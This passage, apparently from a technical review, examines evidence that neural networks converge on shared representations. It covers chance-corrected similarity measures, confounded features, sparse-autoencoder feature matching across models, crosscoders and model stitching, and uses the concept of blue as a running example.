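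Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers often compare all of them and report the best score. A network with 24 layers and another with 32 have 768 pairs of layers. If chance scores averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest of 768 independent scores would be about 0.53. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper networks. Large models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise for two reasons unrelated to shared representations.

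### Correcting for chance by shuffling

To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues estimate chance from the networks' own activations. They leave one network's table as it is and shuffle the rows of the other, so that the picture of a blue car might be paired with the caption for a cathedral. Any remaining similarity is accidental. They repeat this hundreds of times and find a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is:

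corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the raw score is below τ

For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17, while a perfect score stays at 1. If the researcher reports the best pair of layers, each shuffle has to repeat the search for the best pair. The researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer and uses the best score from each shuffle to calculate the threshold.

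Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly a language model's capability correlated with its similarity to vision models:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias adjustment | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, converted to a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
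| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.)

Most of the trend in the global measures, which depend on distances or inner products across the whole dataset, therefore seems to come from width and depth. But the correlation of 0.45 for linear CKA is not negligible, so the evidence against global convergence is less clear-cut there than for the bias-adjusted version. The tendency of better models to be more alike weakened, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both the global and the neighbourhood measures.

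The networks still agreed almost as much on which items are neighbours, but not on how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of items and is sensitive to their exact distances. At its narrowest setting, most pairs of models scored no better than chance. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

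For colour, this would mean that two networks might both put violet among blue's nearest neighbours but disagree about how much closer violet is to blue than green is. The evidence doesn't show even this, because the items were Wikipedia pictures and captions, and two models could agree that two cathedrals are similar without agreeing about any colour.

### What exactly converges?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The results might therefore reflect whether a measure uses exact distances rather than whether it is local or global.

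To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores exact distances. It compares the networks' minimum spanning trees, where each tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. In the earlier example with three colours, network C was network A with one axis stretched fourfold. Both trees consist of the links red–green and red–blue, so the networks score 1, although the correlation between their distances is only 0.07.

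On the same 204 pairs of models, tree scores generally rose with model size after the shuffling correction, much as neighbour scores did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues conclude that relations between items converge globally as well as locally. However, part of this correlation follows from how the trees are constructed. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour relations. The result shows that convergence doesn't depend on one measure, but it is weaker evidence about relations between distant items.

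You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. After putting both networks' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link this weight:

weight = exp(−|log D − log D′| / τ)

D and D′ are the link's lengths in the two networks, and τ is a tolerance here, not the threshold used in the shuffling correction. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1, but less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour scores fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of their original level, and the tree scores fell slightly more, to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%. A stricter rule can only lower the raw score, so some decline was inevitable. The advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. As models get larger, they seem to become more alike in which items they relate to each other, but much less so in the distances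 between those items.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why this might happen. They model a representation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of an object, plus noise. For a blue car, the attributes might include "blue", "car" and "metal". The car's attributes are the same for every network, but each network has its own directions and weights for them. Objects that share many attributes then end up close together in any good network, though their exact distances vary from network to network.

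As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models and found that the resulting features typically matched better across models than the original activations did. They also found that the representations of language models and text-embedding models matched better for common words than for rare ones, as expected if having fewer training examples adds noise. On this account, networks could share a component for blue. But the comparison covers whole sets of features, so a good overall match does not identify a blue feature in each network.

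Bangachev and colleagues also question the explanation of why wider models score higher. Activations in real networks are highly structured, and a wider layer has more room to keep the directions for different attributes nearly perpendicular. This reduces interference between them, so some of the increase with width could be genuine. That is a fair objection to treating activations as random numbers, but a weaker one to the correction, which shuffles the networks' real activations. They also note that Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA. The original case for convergence relied mainly on nearest neighbours, and that evidence survived the correction.

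The strongest recent support for the original claim comes from a narrower setting. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. The predictors had the same architecture, but each received its pictures through a different vision network. Over ten passes through the training data, predictors that used two quite different transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to a reference predictor in most of the environments. Agreement usually dropped between the vision networks and the early predictors, then often recovered during training, so the predictors had not simply inherited their similarity from the vision networks.

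A predictor that received its pictures through ResNet, a convolutional network, was less similar to the reference. It did badly on several tasks, which could have explained the difference, but in one maze environment it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three predictors that closely resembled the reference. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, which is plausible, although the vision networks also differed in size and training.

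*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) also gives some theoretical support for convergence, by analysing a simplified, linear type of network in which perfect alignment can occur. Even in these networks, most solutions with the lowest possible error are not aligned. So good performance alone doesn't make two networks match, and any convergence must also depend on which solutions training tends to find.

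### When blue and sky go together

The shuffling correction removes similarity that arises by chance. It does not remove similarity that arises because two different properties go together in the pictures. Imagine two networks that each reduce a photograph to one number. The first measures how much of the picture is blue, and the second measures how much of it is sky:

| Picture | Blue | Sky |
|---|---|---|
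| Beach | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Field | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forest | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Blue wall | 0.8 | 0 |
| Orange sunset | 0 | 0.8 |

With only the beach, the field and the forest, the distances between pictures are identical in both networks, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) and mutual nearest neighbours both give a score of 1. A thousand ordinary landscapes could give nearly the same result. The scores would also be well above those from shuffled data, however many shuffles were run, because blue and sky are related in those pictures. Adding the wall and the sunset lowers the RSA score for the five pictures to −0.40.

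Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) used real networks to demonstrate the problem in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one image network on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and a second on the same photographs with one pixel added to each, whose position indicated the category. They chose the pixel positions so that the distances between them resembled the first network's distances between categories.

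The second network came to rely entirely on the pixel. It classified pictures perfectly when the pixel was there and did no better than chance when it wasn't. Yet on pictures with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was close to the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the first network's distances, or when the test pictures had no added pixel.

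The same trick worked when networks were compared with brains. A network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. For human brain data, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate things far from inanimate ones and faces near other faces. The resulting network scored as high as a normal one, even though they hadn't copied the brain's distances.

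The problem in the last experiment is more realistic because many properties follow such hierarchies. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than they resemble planes and ships. Two networks could therefore arrange these categories similarly even if one relied on shape and the other on colour. Dujmović and colleagues don't claim that this explains any particular published result. Showing that it does would require finding the property responsible. In a later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they call for more studies that manipulate the images.

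Landau and Keren also apply their argument about correlation to the Platonic hypothesis. They think a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to consider what networks use their representations for. In the example above, a task that requires the right answer for both the blue wall and the sunset would expose the difference.

### How training and test data affect the scores

Networks may also be alike because people trained them in similar ways. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports experiments on models ranging from small classifiers to large language models. In many settings, models were more similar when their training datasets or tasks overlapped more. This is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, under which data and tasks should constrain representations. But it makes agreement between today's models weaker evidence about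 the world, because many of them learned from similar collections of pictures and text. Huh and colleagues raise the related concern that researchers often try to build systems that perform and reason like people, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The training objective also affects similarity scores. In the original comparison, CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, scored higher for similarity to language models than other vision models did. Their scores fell after further training to classify pictures.

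In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with similar representations of one set of pictures also have similar representations of another. The training objective was an important influence. Similarities between self-supervised vision models, which learn from pictures without labels, were more consistent across datasets than similarities between models trained on labels or captions. The link between similarity and behaviour also depended on the dataset, and was strongest for datasets limited to a single domain.

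A score from one dataset can therefore overstate or understate how similar two networks are. The networks may match on landscapes because blue and sky occur together, but differ on photographs of cars. They may also differ on landscapes because one is more sensitive to texture, but agree on plain coloured patches. Repeating the comparison on a second collection of landscapes would mostly give the same result, so using several datasets helps only if each separates features that occur together in the others.

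### Is blue part of the match?

A corrected score from a varied dataset, like the whole-palette scores in the colour studies, is weak evidence about any one concept. Suppose two networks share 16% of their nearest neighbours on 1,000 pictures, and blue matters for only 50 of them. If the second network lost all its information about blue and agreement on those 50 pictures fell to 1%, the overall score would drop only from 0.16 to about 0.153. The choice of pictures could easily cause a difference of that size.

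A researcher could run a more specific test by creating pictures of 100 objects, each in the same ten colours with equal brightness, and comparing each picture's three nearest neighbours in the two networks. A baseline made by ordinary shuffling would not be enough, because two networks that recognise mugs but ignore colour would still score above it by grouping the ten mug pictures together.

The researcher should instead shuffle the colours within each object, so that the blue mug in one network might be paired with the red mug in the other, but never with a chair. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups when items are not independent, and the same method can isolate how much colour contributes. Two networks that ignored colour would score no better with the correct pairs than with the shuffled ones, so if the correct pairs score clearly higher, the agreement depends on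 colour.

Because the nearest-neighbour score is an average over pictures, the researcher can also report it for the blue pictures alone. A high score for those would be much better evidence about blue than any figure for the whole dataset. It still wouldn't prove that both networks have a feature for blue, since the blue pictures could be grouped together because both networks detect every other colour.

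Two networks can both have a concept and still get a low similarity score on the whole dataset. Blue might lie along one direction that accounts for 1% of the variation in each network's activations, while the other 99% differs completely. CKA and nearest-neighbour comparisons would then mostly reflect the differences, even if a linear probe could identify blue almost perfectly in both networks.

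## Can single features be matched between networks?

A score for a whole layer depends very little on any one concept, so researchers have also tried to match the parts of two networks one by one. The universality claim in interpretability is that different networks form the same features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, trace this claim to a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues. Li and colleagues had already tried to match single neurons in 2016. They compared networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, looking for neurons whose activations rose and fell together on the same inputs. Gurnee and colleagues later did the same with GPT-2 language models.

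Neurons are poor units for matching features between networks, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Under the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons.

Suppose each input contains exactly one of four concepts: blue, violins, horses or Tuesdays. In one network, the first unit is active for blue and violins, and the second for blue and horses. Only blue activates both, so the network can distinguish it from the other three concepts. Another network has a unit that is active for blue and Tuesdays. If the four concepts are equally common, that unit is uncorrelated with either unit in the first network, even though all three help to represent blue.

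Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose dictionary entries are each meant to represent one concept. SAEs also work for any architecture, including those with nothing that corresponds to another architecture's neurons.

### How to match features

To match features, a researcher trains an SAE on a layer of each network, runs the same inputs through both networks, and records how strongly each entry is active on every input. Each entry i in the first dictionary then gets this score:

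match(i) = highest correlation of fᵢ with gⱼ, over all entries j in the second dictionary

Here fᵢ is the list of entry i's strengths on all the inputs, and gⱼ is the same list for entry j in the other network. In the earlier example, entry 3,117 was active on 900 of 1,000 blue patches and 50 of 1,000 others. Suppose an entry in the second network is active on 940 of these 2,000 patches, including 880 of the 950 that activate entry 3,117. If the researcher treats each entry as either on or off, the correlation is 0.87.

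Several entries may have the same best partner. A researcher who wants strict pairs can use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

The researcher also has to estimate how strong a match could arise by chance, because the highest of several hundred thousand correlations is well above zero even if the dictionaries are unrelated.

When both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same network, the researcher can compare the directions of their entries without running any inputs. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between separately trained networks, the cosine means little until the researcher aligns the two networks' coordinates.

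### A Transformer and a Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared two small language models with different architectures. Pythia-160M is a transformer, while Mamba-130M replaces attention with a running state that it updates word by word. Both learned from the same collection of text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 entries on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, then ran a million tokens through both models. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the best match across all of Mamba's layers.

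They repeated the search with three other sets of dictionaries:

| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs for a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs for Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity | below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

Mamba's score is 0.319 short of a perfect 1. A gap of 0.194 appears even when both dictionaries come from the same network. Retraining the network adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds only 0.044. The 0.044 may be slightly too low, because Mamba's 24 layers provided twice as many candidates for each match as Pythia's 12. Still, architecture seems to matter less here than the randomness of the SAEs.

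Matching neurons instead of features gave an average of only 0.291, against 0.078 for chance. The matched features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 8.

The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. For features with a broader theme, Wang and colleagues found that a low correlation doesn't always mean the features differ in content. One network's feature for blue might respond most strongly to navy and the other's to sky blue, which would lower the correlation. Because of this ambiguity, the researchers could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

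### Do matched features have the same neighbours?

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features that match individually are also arranged in the same way, for example whether the directions for "blue" and "violet" are equally close in both networks. They paired features by correlation and made a table of feature directions for each network, with paired features in the same row. They then compared the tables using similarity measures that are usually applied to tables with one row per picture.

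One of the measures was SVCCA, which discards the directions in which a table varies least and then applies canonical correlation analysis to the rest. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave 0.195, compared with less than 0.001 for random pairs. Unlike SVCCA, RSA is affected by stretching, so its lower score may mean that the two networks place their features in similar subspaces but at different distances from one another.

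These scores describe only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose features shared no word among the tokens that activated them most, and pairs in which one feature was the partner of several others. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. Requiring a shared word favours real matches, so we can't infer much about the other 80% from these scores.

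The researchers also tested groups of features with a common theme. Between two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings of the same features. Between two Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 for random pairings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same test would suit a group of colour features.

### Two dictionaries for one network

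If a blue feature in one network has no match in another, the second network may lack the feature, or its SAE may have missed it. To measure how often SAEs miss features, Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same model, Llama 3 8B. The SAEs used the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so differences between networks could not explain any unmatched features.

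An SAE has one set of weights for detecting each entry and another for rebuilding the activations from it. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair entries between SAEs, once with each set of weights. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 30% of the roughly 131,000 entries were shared.

A smaller model, Pythia-160M, with 32,768 entries per SAE, did somewhat better at 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on it, about 35% of the entries in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these entries were easy to interpret. One responded to "the" and other words common in legal language, and a language model given this description could predict with 91% accuracy which texts activated the entry. The entry paired with it in another SAE responded to punctuation and short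 connecting words.

The overlap shrank with larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that use an L1 penalty to keep most entries at zero than for TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input. Earlier studies that found an overlap above 90% had used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

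This makes a failed match between networks hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher finds a blue entry for one network and thinks there is a 50% chance that a second network also has the feature. If the tool finds a feature again only 30% of the time, a failed match should lower that estimate to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.41

If a tool found the same features again 95% of the time, the same failure would lower the estimate to about 5%. The score for two SAEs on one network should therefore be treated as the maximum for any score between two networks. Wang and colleagues' 0.681 should be judged against a maximum of 0.806 rather than 1.

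The ceiling can mislead if the SAEs aren't independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another group had matched features so successfully between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

### Which features come back?

An average ceiling doesn't show how reliably SAEs find a particular feature, such as blue. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured reliability for each feature in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. For every entry in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an entry whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

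The average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of entries were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. Agreement was higher than in Paulo and Belrose's study, probably because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule ignored the detecting weights.

Unstable features mattered less to the network. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for their lower activity. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, while more of the stable ones responded to phrases or groups of related meanings. A common concept like blue may therefore have a higher ceiling for matching than the average feature. A researcher could test this by training 20 SAEs on the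 same network and counting how many contain a feature for blue.

Individual unstable entries rarely reappeared in another SAE, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every SAE, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while the entries for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Each SAE had found the plane but represented it with different directions.

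Hue could be a case of this kind, since hues form a circle, which fits in a plane. One SAE might have entries for red, green and blue, and another for yellow, turquoise and magenta. If the hues are evenly spaced, each entry is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, which gives a cosine of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, nothing would match, although both dictionaries describe the same circle. A researcher should check whether the colour entries of the two dictionaries span the same plane before deciding that blue is missing.

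Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more consistent:

- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.
- *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each entry's detecting weights to its direction, which leaves fewer solutions for training to choose between.
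- *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pursues the same goal by constraining the size of the weights.

More training alone doesn't make every entry in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of entries were still unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. Switching to an L1 penalty reduced that share to 0.3% at a similar level of sparsity, but the SAE then explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% before.

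Consistency between SAE dictionaries doesn't guarantee accuracy, since starting every SAE from the same seed would make the dictionaries agree without improving any of them. A lack of consistency is still a useful warning. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the automatic explanations could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

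### Comparing a feature with a whole layer

Another way to reduce the problem is to compare a concept with the second network's activations instead of its dictionary entries. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, take a concept from one network and try to predict its strength in each picture from a weighted sum of the other network's activations. The concept's similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This method can detect that the second network represents blue even if its dictionary has no entry for blue.

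They tested the method on a case with a known answer. Two image networks with the same architecture learned to identify birds from photographs, some of which had a pink square added. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, and on no others. For the second, it appeared on half of all pictures, regardless of species, so that the network would learn to ignore it. Both networks were about 34% accurate. The first network had a concept for the pink square, and the second network's activations predicted that concept with a correlation of about zero. At least two other concepts matched well, so the method had isolated the intended difference.

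In a comparison of two ordinary networks, a convolutional network and a transformer, the convolutional network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The closest prediction of that concept from the transformer responded too strongly to weights and gym equipment and too weakly to the people.

A good prediction has the same limits as any linear probe, so it can't show that the second network has a separate feature for blue.

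### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can also train a single dictionary on several networks at once, rather than matching separate dictionaries afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) did this with three image networks: DinoV2, which learned from pictures alone; SigLIP, which learned from pictures and captions; and a transformer (ViT) trained to classify pictures. The dictionary has 6,144 entries. Each entry has separate detecting weights and a separate direction for each network, but its number refers to the same feature in all three.

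At each training step, the procedure picks one network at random, converts its activations into strengths for the entries, and uses those strengths to reconstruct the activations of all three networks. The loss is the sum of the three reconstruction errors, so it is low only if the strengths calculated from DinoV2 also predict the activations of SigLIP and ViT on the same picture.

Among the 100 entries that contributed most to the reconstruction, the researchers found one that responded to blue and one that responded to yellow in all three networks, across many kinds of object. This is some of the most direct evidence so far of a shared feature for blue.

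An entry can be active equally often in each network but on different pictures, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often it was active on the same picture in all three networks. For roughly the first 100 entries, between 50% and 80% of the activations in one network coincided with activations in both of the others. The percentage was lower for entries further down the list.

But the training procedure rewards entries that work for every network, so it may encourage shared features as well as find them. The problem is easiest to calculate for a crosscoder, a joint dictionary that computes one set of strengths from both networks' activations together:

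ĥᴬ = bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

ĥᴮ = bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Both lines use the same strengths f, but each entry has one direction for network A and another for network B. If an entry's direction for B is close to zero in length, the entry belongs only to A.

Suppose A has a colour camera and a feature for blue. B has a black-and-white camera, and its nearest feature is for bright, smooth areas near the top of the picture. In the earlier outdoor photographs, B's feature would be active on 80% of the 500 blue patches and 20% of the 500 others. If an entry has a strength of 1 on blue patches and 0 elsewhere, the direction for B that minimises the error is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the direction of B's own feature. If both networks' feature directions have length 1, B's share of the entry's total length is 0.6 / 1.6, or about 0.38.

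*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) counts entries with a share between 0.3 and 0.7 as shared. By that rule, the two networks share a feature for blue, although B can't see colour. A separate entry for B's feature would improve the reconstruction but increase the number of active entries, which the training discourages.

That study compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each word. The crosscoder classified 18,940 entries as shared and 910 as exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. Many of the shared entries had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models, and the study concludes that the standard method overestimates what they share. The conclusion is plausible, but the directions are weak evidence for it, because two separately trained models could represent the same feature in perpendicular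 directions just because their coordinates differ.

In a standard crosscoder, almost no dictionary entry is strictly exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead divides the dictionary into three parts, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both, and fixes the other model's directions at zero in the exclusive parts. This removes the pressure to share entries but might introduce the opposite error. If the shared part is too small, a feature common to both models could end up in both exclusive parts and be mistaken for a difference between them.

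Thasarathan and colleagues compared their joint dictionary with SAEs trained on each network separately, counting two entries as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Only 23% of the joint dictionary's entries had a match in SigLIP's own SAE, 26% in DinoV2's and 38% in ViT's. They suggest that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses. Alternatively, joint training may create entries that fit no single network very well. Random seeds could also explain much of the mismatch, since two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds might not agree much better.

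Thasarathan and colleagues use separate detecting weights for each network, so a researcher could test whether a blue feature is shared or forced. The researcher would show both networks a blue wall and an orange sunset, and check whether the "blue" entry is active for the wall and inactive for the sunset in each.

### Are features the same up to a rotation?

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* attributes the mismatch between networks to a difference in coordinates. The paper and an accompanying forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, are by one independent researcher, Jordan McCann, and the largest networks tested have only 71 million parameters. McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia-70m model and applied it to others that differed only in random seed. In most layers, the SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than always guessing their average would. McCann then found the rotation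 that best aligned the two models' activations. After this one correction, the SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

Explaining a high share of the variance is good evidence that the activations have a similar overall shape, but not that the features match. In a smaller network, an SAE explained 98% to 99% of the variance in real activations from another seed after rotation. It explained almost as much, 94% to 98%, in random noise with the same average and correlations as the real activations.

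McCann also tested more directly whether the same entry responded to the same words in two Pythia models. Before rotation, the average correlation was below 0.08 in every layer. After rotation, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 across layers, and between 15% and 51% of entries had a correlation above 0.5. So a rotation recovers part of the match between features but leaves a lot unexplained.

McCann reports that the rotations look completely random, yet even without any rotation, the average entry in one model's SAE had a cosine of more than 0.9 with its nearest counterpart in another's. In 512 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same seed and stayed close to their starting directions, as may have happened with Gemma Scope. In that case, the high cosines would not be evidence about the models.

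### Translating through the data

John Wentworth proposed comparing networks without matching units or dictionary entries. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, he imagines a device, the pragmascope, that takes in a trained network and returns the abstractions it uses. He compares it to a thermometer, which is useful only because a single number predicts which way heat will flow between almost any two objects. Similarly, the pragmascope's usefulness would depend on different architectures learning the same abstractions from the same data.

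As a first step, Wentworth suggested translating everything one network had learned into the terms of another. The experiment uses two networks with different architectures, trained on the same data until they make no errors on it. From that point, small changes to most combinations of weights do no harm, but a few combinations are steep, meaning that small changes quickly increase the error. These should involve what the network has learned. The experiment then has four steps:

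1. Find a steep direction in the first network's weights.
2. Calculate the small change to the training data that would have shifted the trained weights in that direction.
3. Calculate how the same change to the data would shift the second network's weights.
4. Check whether that shift follows the second network's own steep directions, as Wentworth predicted.

Steps 2 and 3 both rely on this relation:

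H Δθ = −C Δx

Δx is the change to the data, and Δθ is the resulting change to the trained weights. H describes the curvature of the error as the weights change, and C describes how a change to the data alone alters the slope of the error. Each network has its own H and C, but Δx is the same for both, so it can be used to relate changes in one network's weights to changes in the other's. Wentworth acknowledged that the method would not separate what a network has learned into individual concepts, so it could not isolate the concept of blue.

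Readers raised two objections. The first was that the data often allow several equally good solutions. If every picture has a white background, for instance, each network can use a different set of background pixels as a constant, and a change designed for one set would have no particular effect on the other network. The second was that H depends only on how outputs respond to inputs and weights, so two networks that make no errors might match for reasons unrelated to their internal concepts.

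Wentworth later reported trying the experiment on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. A handful of images that the network had misclassified, or had only just classified correctly, dominated all the effects, and the pattern he had predicted hardly mattered. This is unsurprising because, in the simplest case of two classes, an image contributes to H in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. An image with p = 0.5 contributes 0.25 and one with p = 0.999 contributes about 0.001, so one borderline image counts as much as about 250 confident ones. A reader suggested reweighting the images, but Wentworth had spent little time on the classifier before moving on to networks that generate images.

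Wentworth had more success with a different test. He took two generative networks, found inputs for which they produced nearly the same image, and calculated which small changes to the image each network could make by adjusting its input. The two sets of changes roughly matched. He called this "rough heuristic testing" and said it revealed little about the networks' internals.

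## Does a concept taken from one network work in another?

Two features that respond to the same pictures may still have different effects in their networks. In a stricter test, the researcher takes the direction for blue from network A, translates it into network B's coordinates, adds it to B's activations and checks whether B behaves as if its input were blue. If B sorts fruit, it should become more likely to label redcurrants as blueberries, but it should still recognise bananas.

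The test needs a translator, a function that turns A's activations into activations for B. Researchers have to learn this function from data, and how they learn it largely determines what a successful transfer means.

### Joining two networks

The oldest version of the test transfers a whole layer instead of one concept. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, showing that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places also worked in AlexNet, an early object-recognition network. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed the idea into a general way of comparing networks:

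1. Train A and B separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut both networks at a chosen layer, and keep the front of A and the back of B.
3. Insert a small trainable layer, the stitch, between the two parts. It is usually linear.
4. Train only the stitch, so that the combined network makes as few errors as possible.
5. Test the combined network on new pictures and subtract B's own error rate. The difference is the stitching penalty.

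If B alone misclassifies 5% of pictures and the combined network 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points.

Bansal and colleagues joined networks that differed only in their seeds and training samples, and found almost no penalty at any layer. They also joined a network trained on labelled pictures with one trained mostly on unlabelled pictures. The CKA scores for this pair ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points. CKA and stitching can disagree because a stitch can ignore units that don't matter. If someone added 1,000 random units to A's layer, the CKA score would fall, but the stitch could give them all a weight of zero.

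These results suggested that successful networks learn roughly the same representations. However, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one small image network could feed a much earlier layer of another and the combined network would still be accurate. They suspected that the stitch produces an input that leads to the right answers but differs from what the earlier layer normally receives.

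### Colour stitched into a digit reader

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, deliberately paired two networks trained on unrelated tasks. The first learned to name the colour of plain patches, choosing from ten colours, and the second learned to read grey handwritten digits. The researchers trained the stitch to match each colour to a digit, such as red to 0 and green to 1.

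The digit network alone classified 99.0% of digits correctly. The combined network classified 100% of the colour patches correctly, at every layer where the researchers joined the two. The networks are compatible by the usual standard, although one was never trained on digits and the other was never trained on colours.

The comparison may be unfair because the two scores come from different tasks. Another experiment avoided this problem by using the same test pictures throughout, which showed digits on backgrounds whose colour always corresponded to the digit. The researchers joined the front of a network that identified digits by colour to the back of one that identified them by shape. The combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

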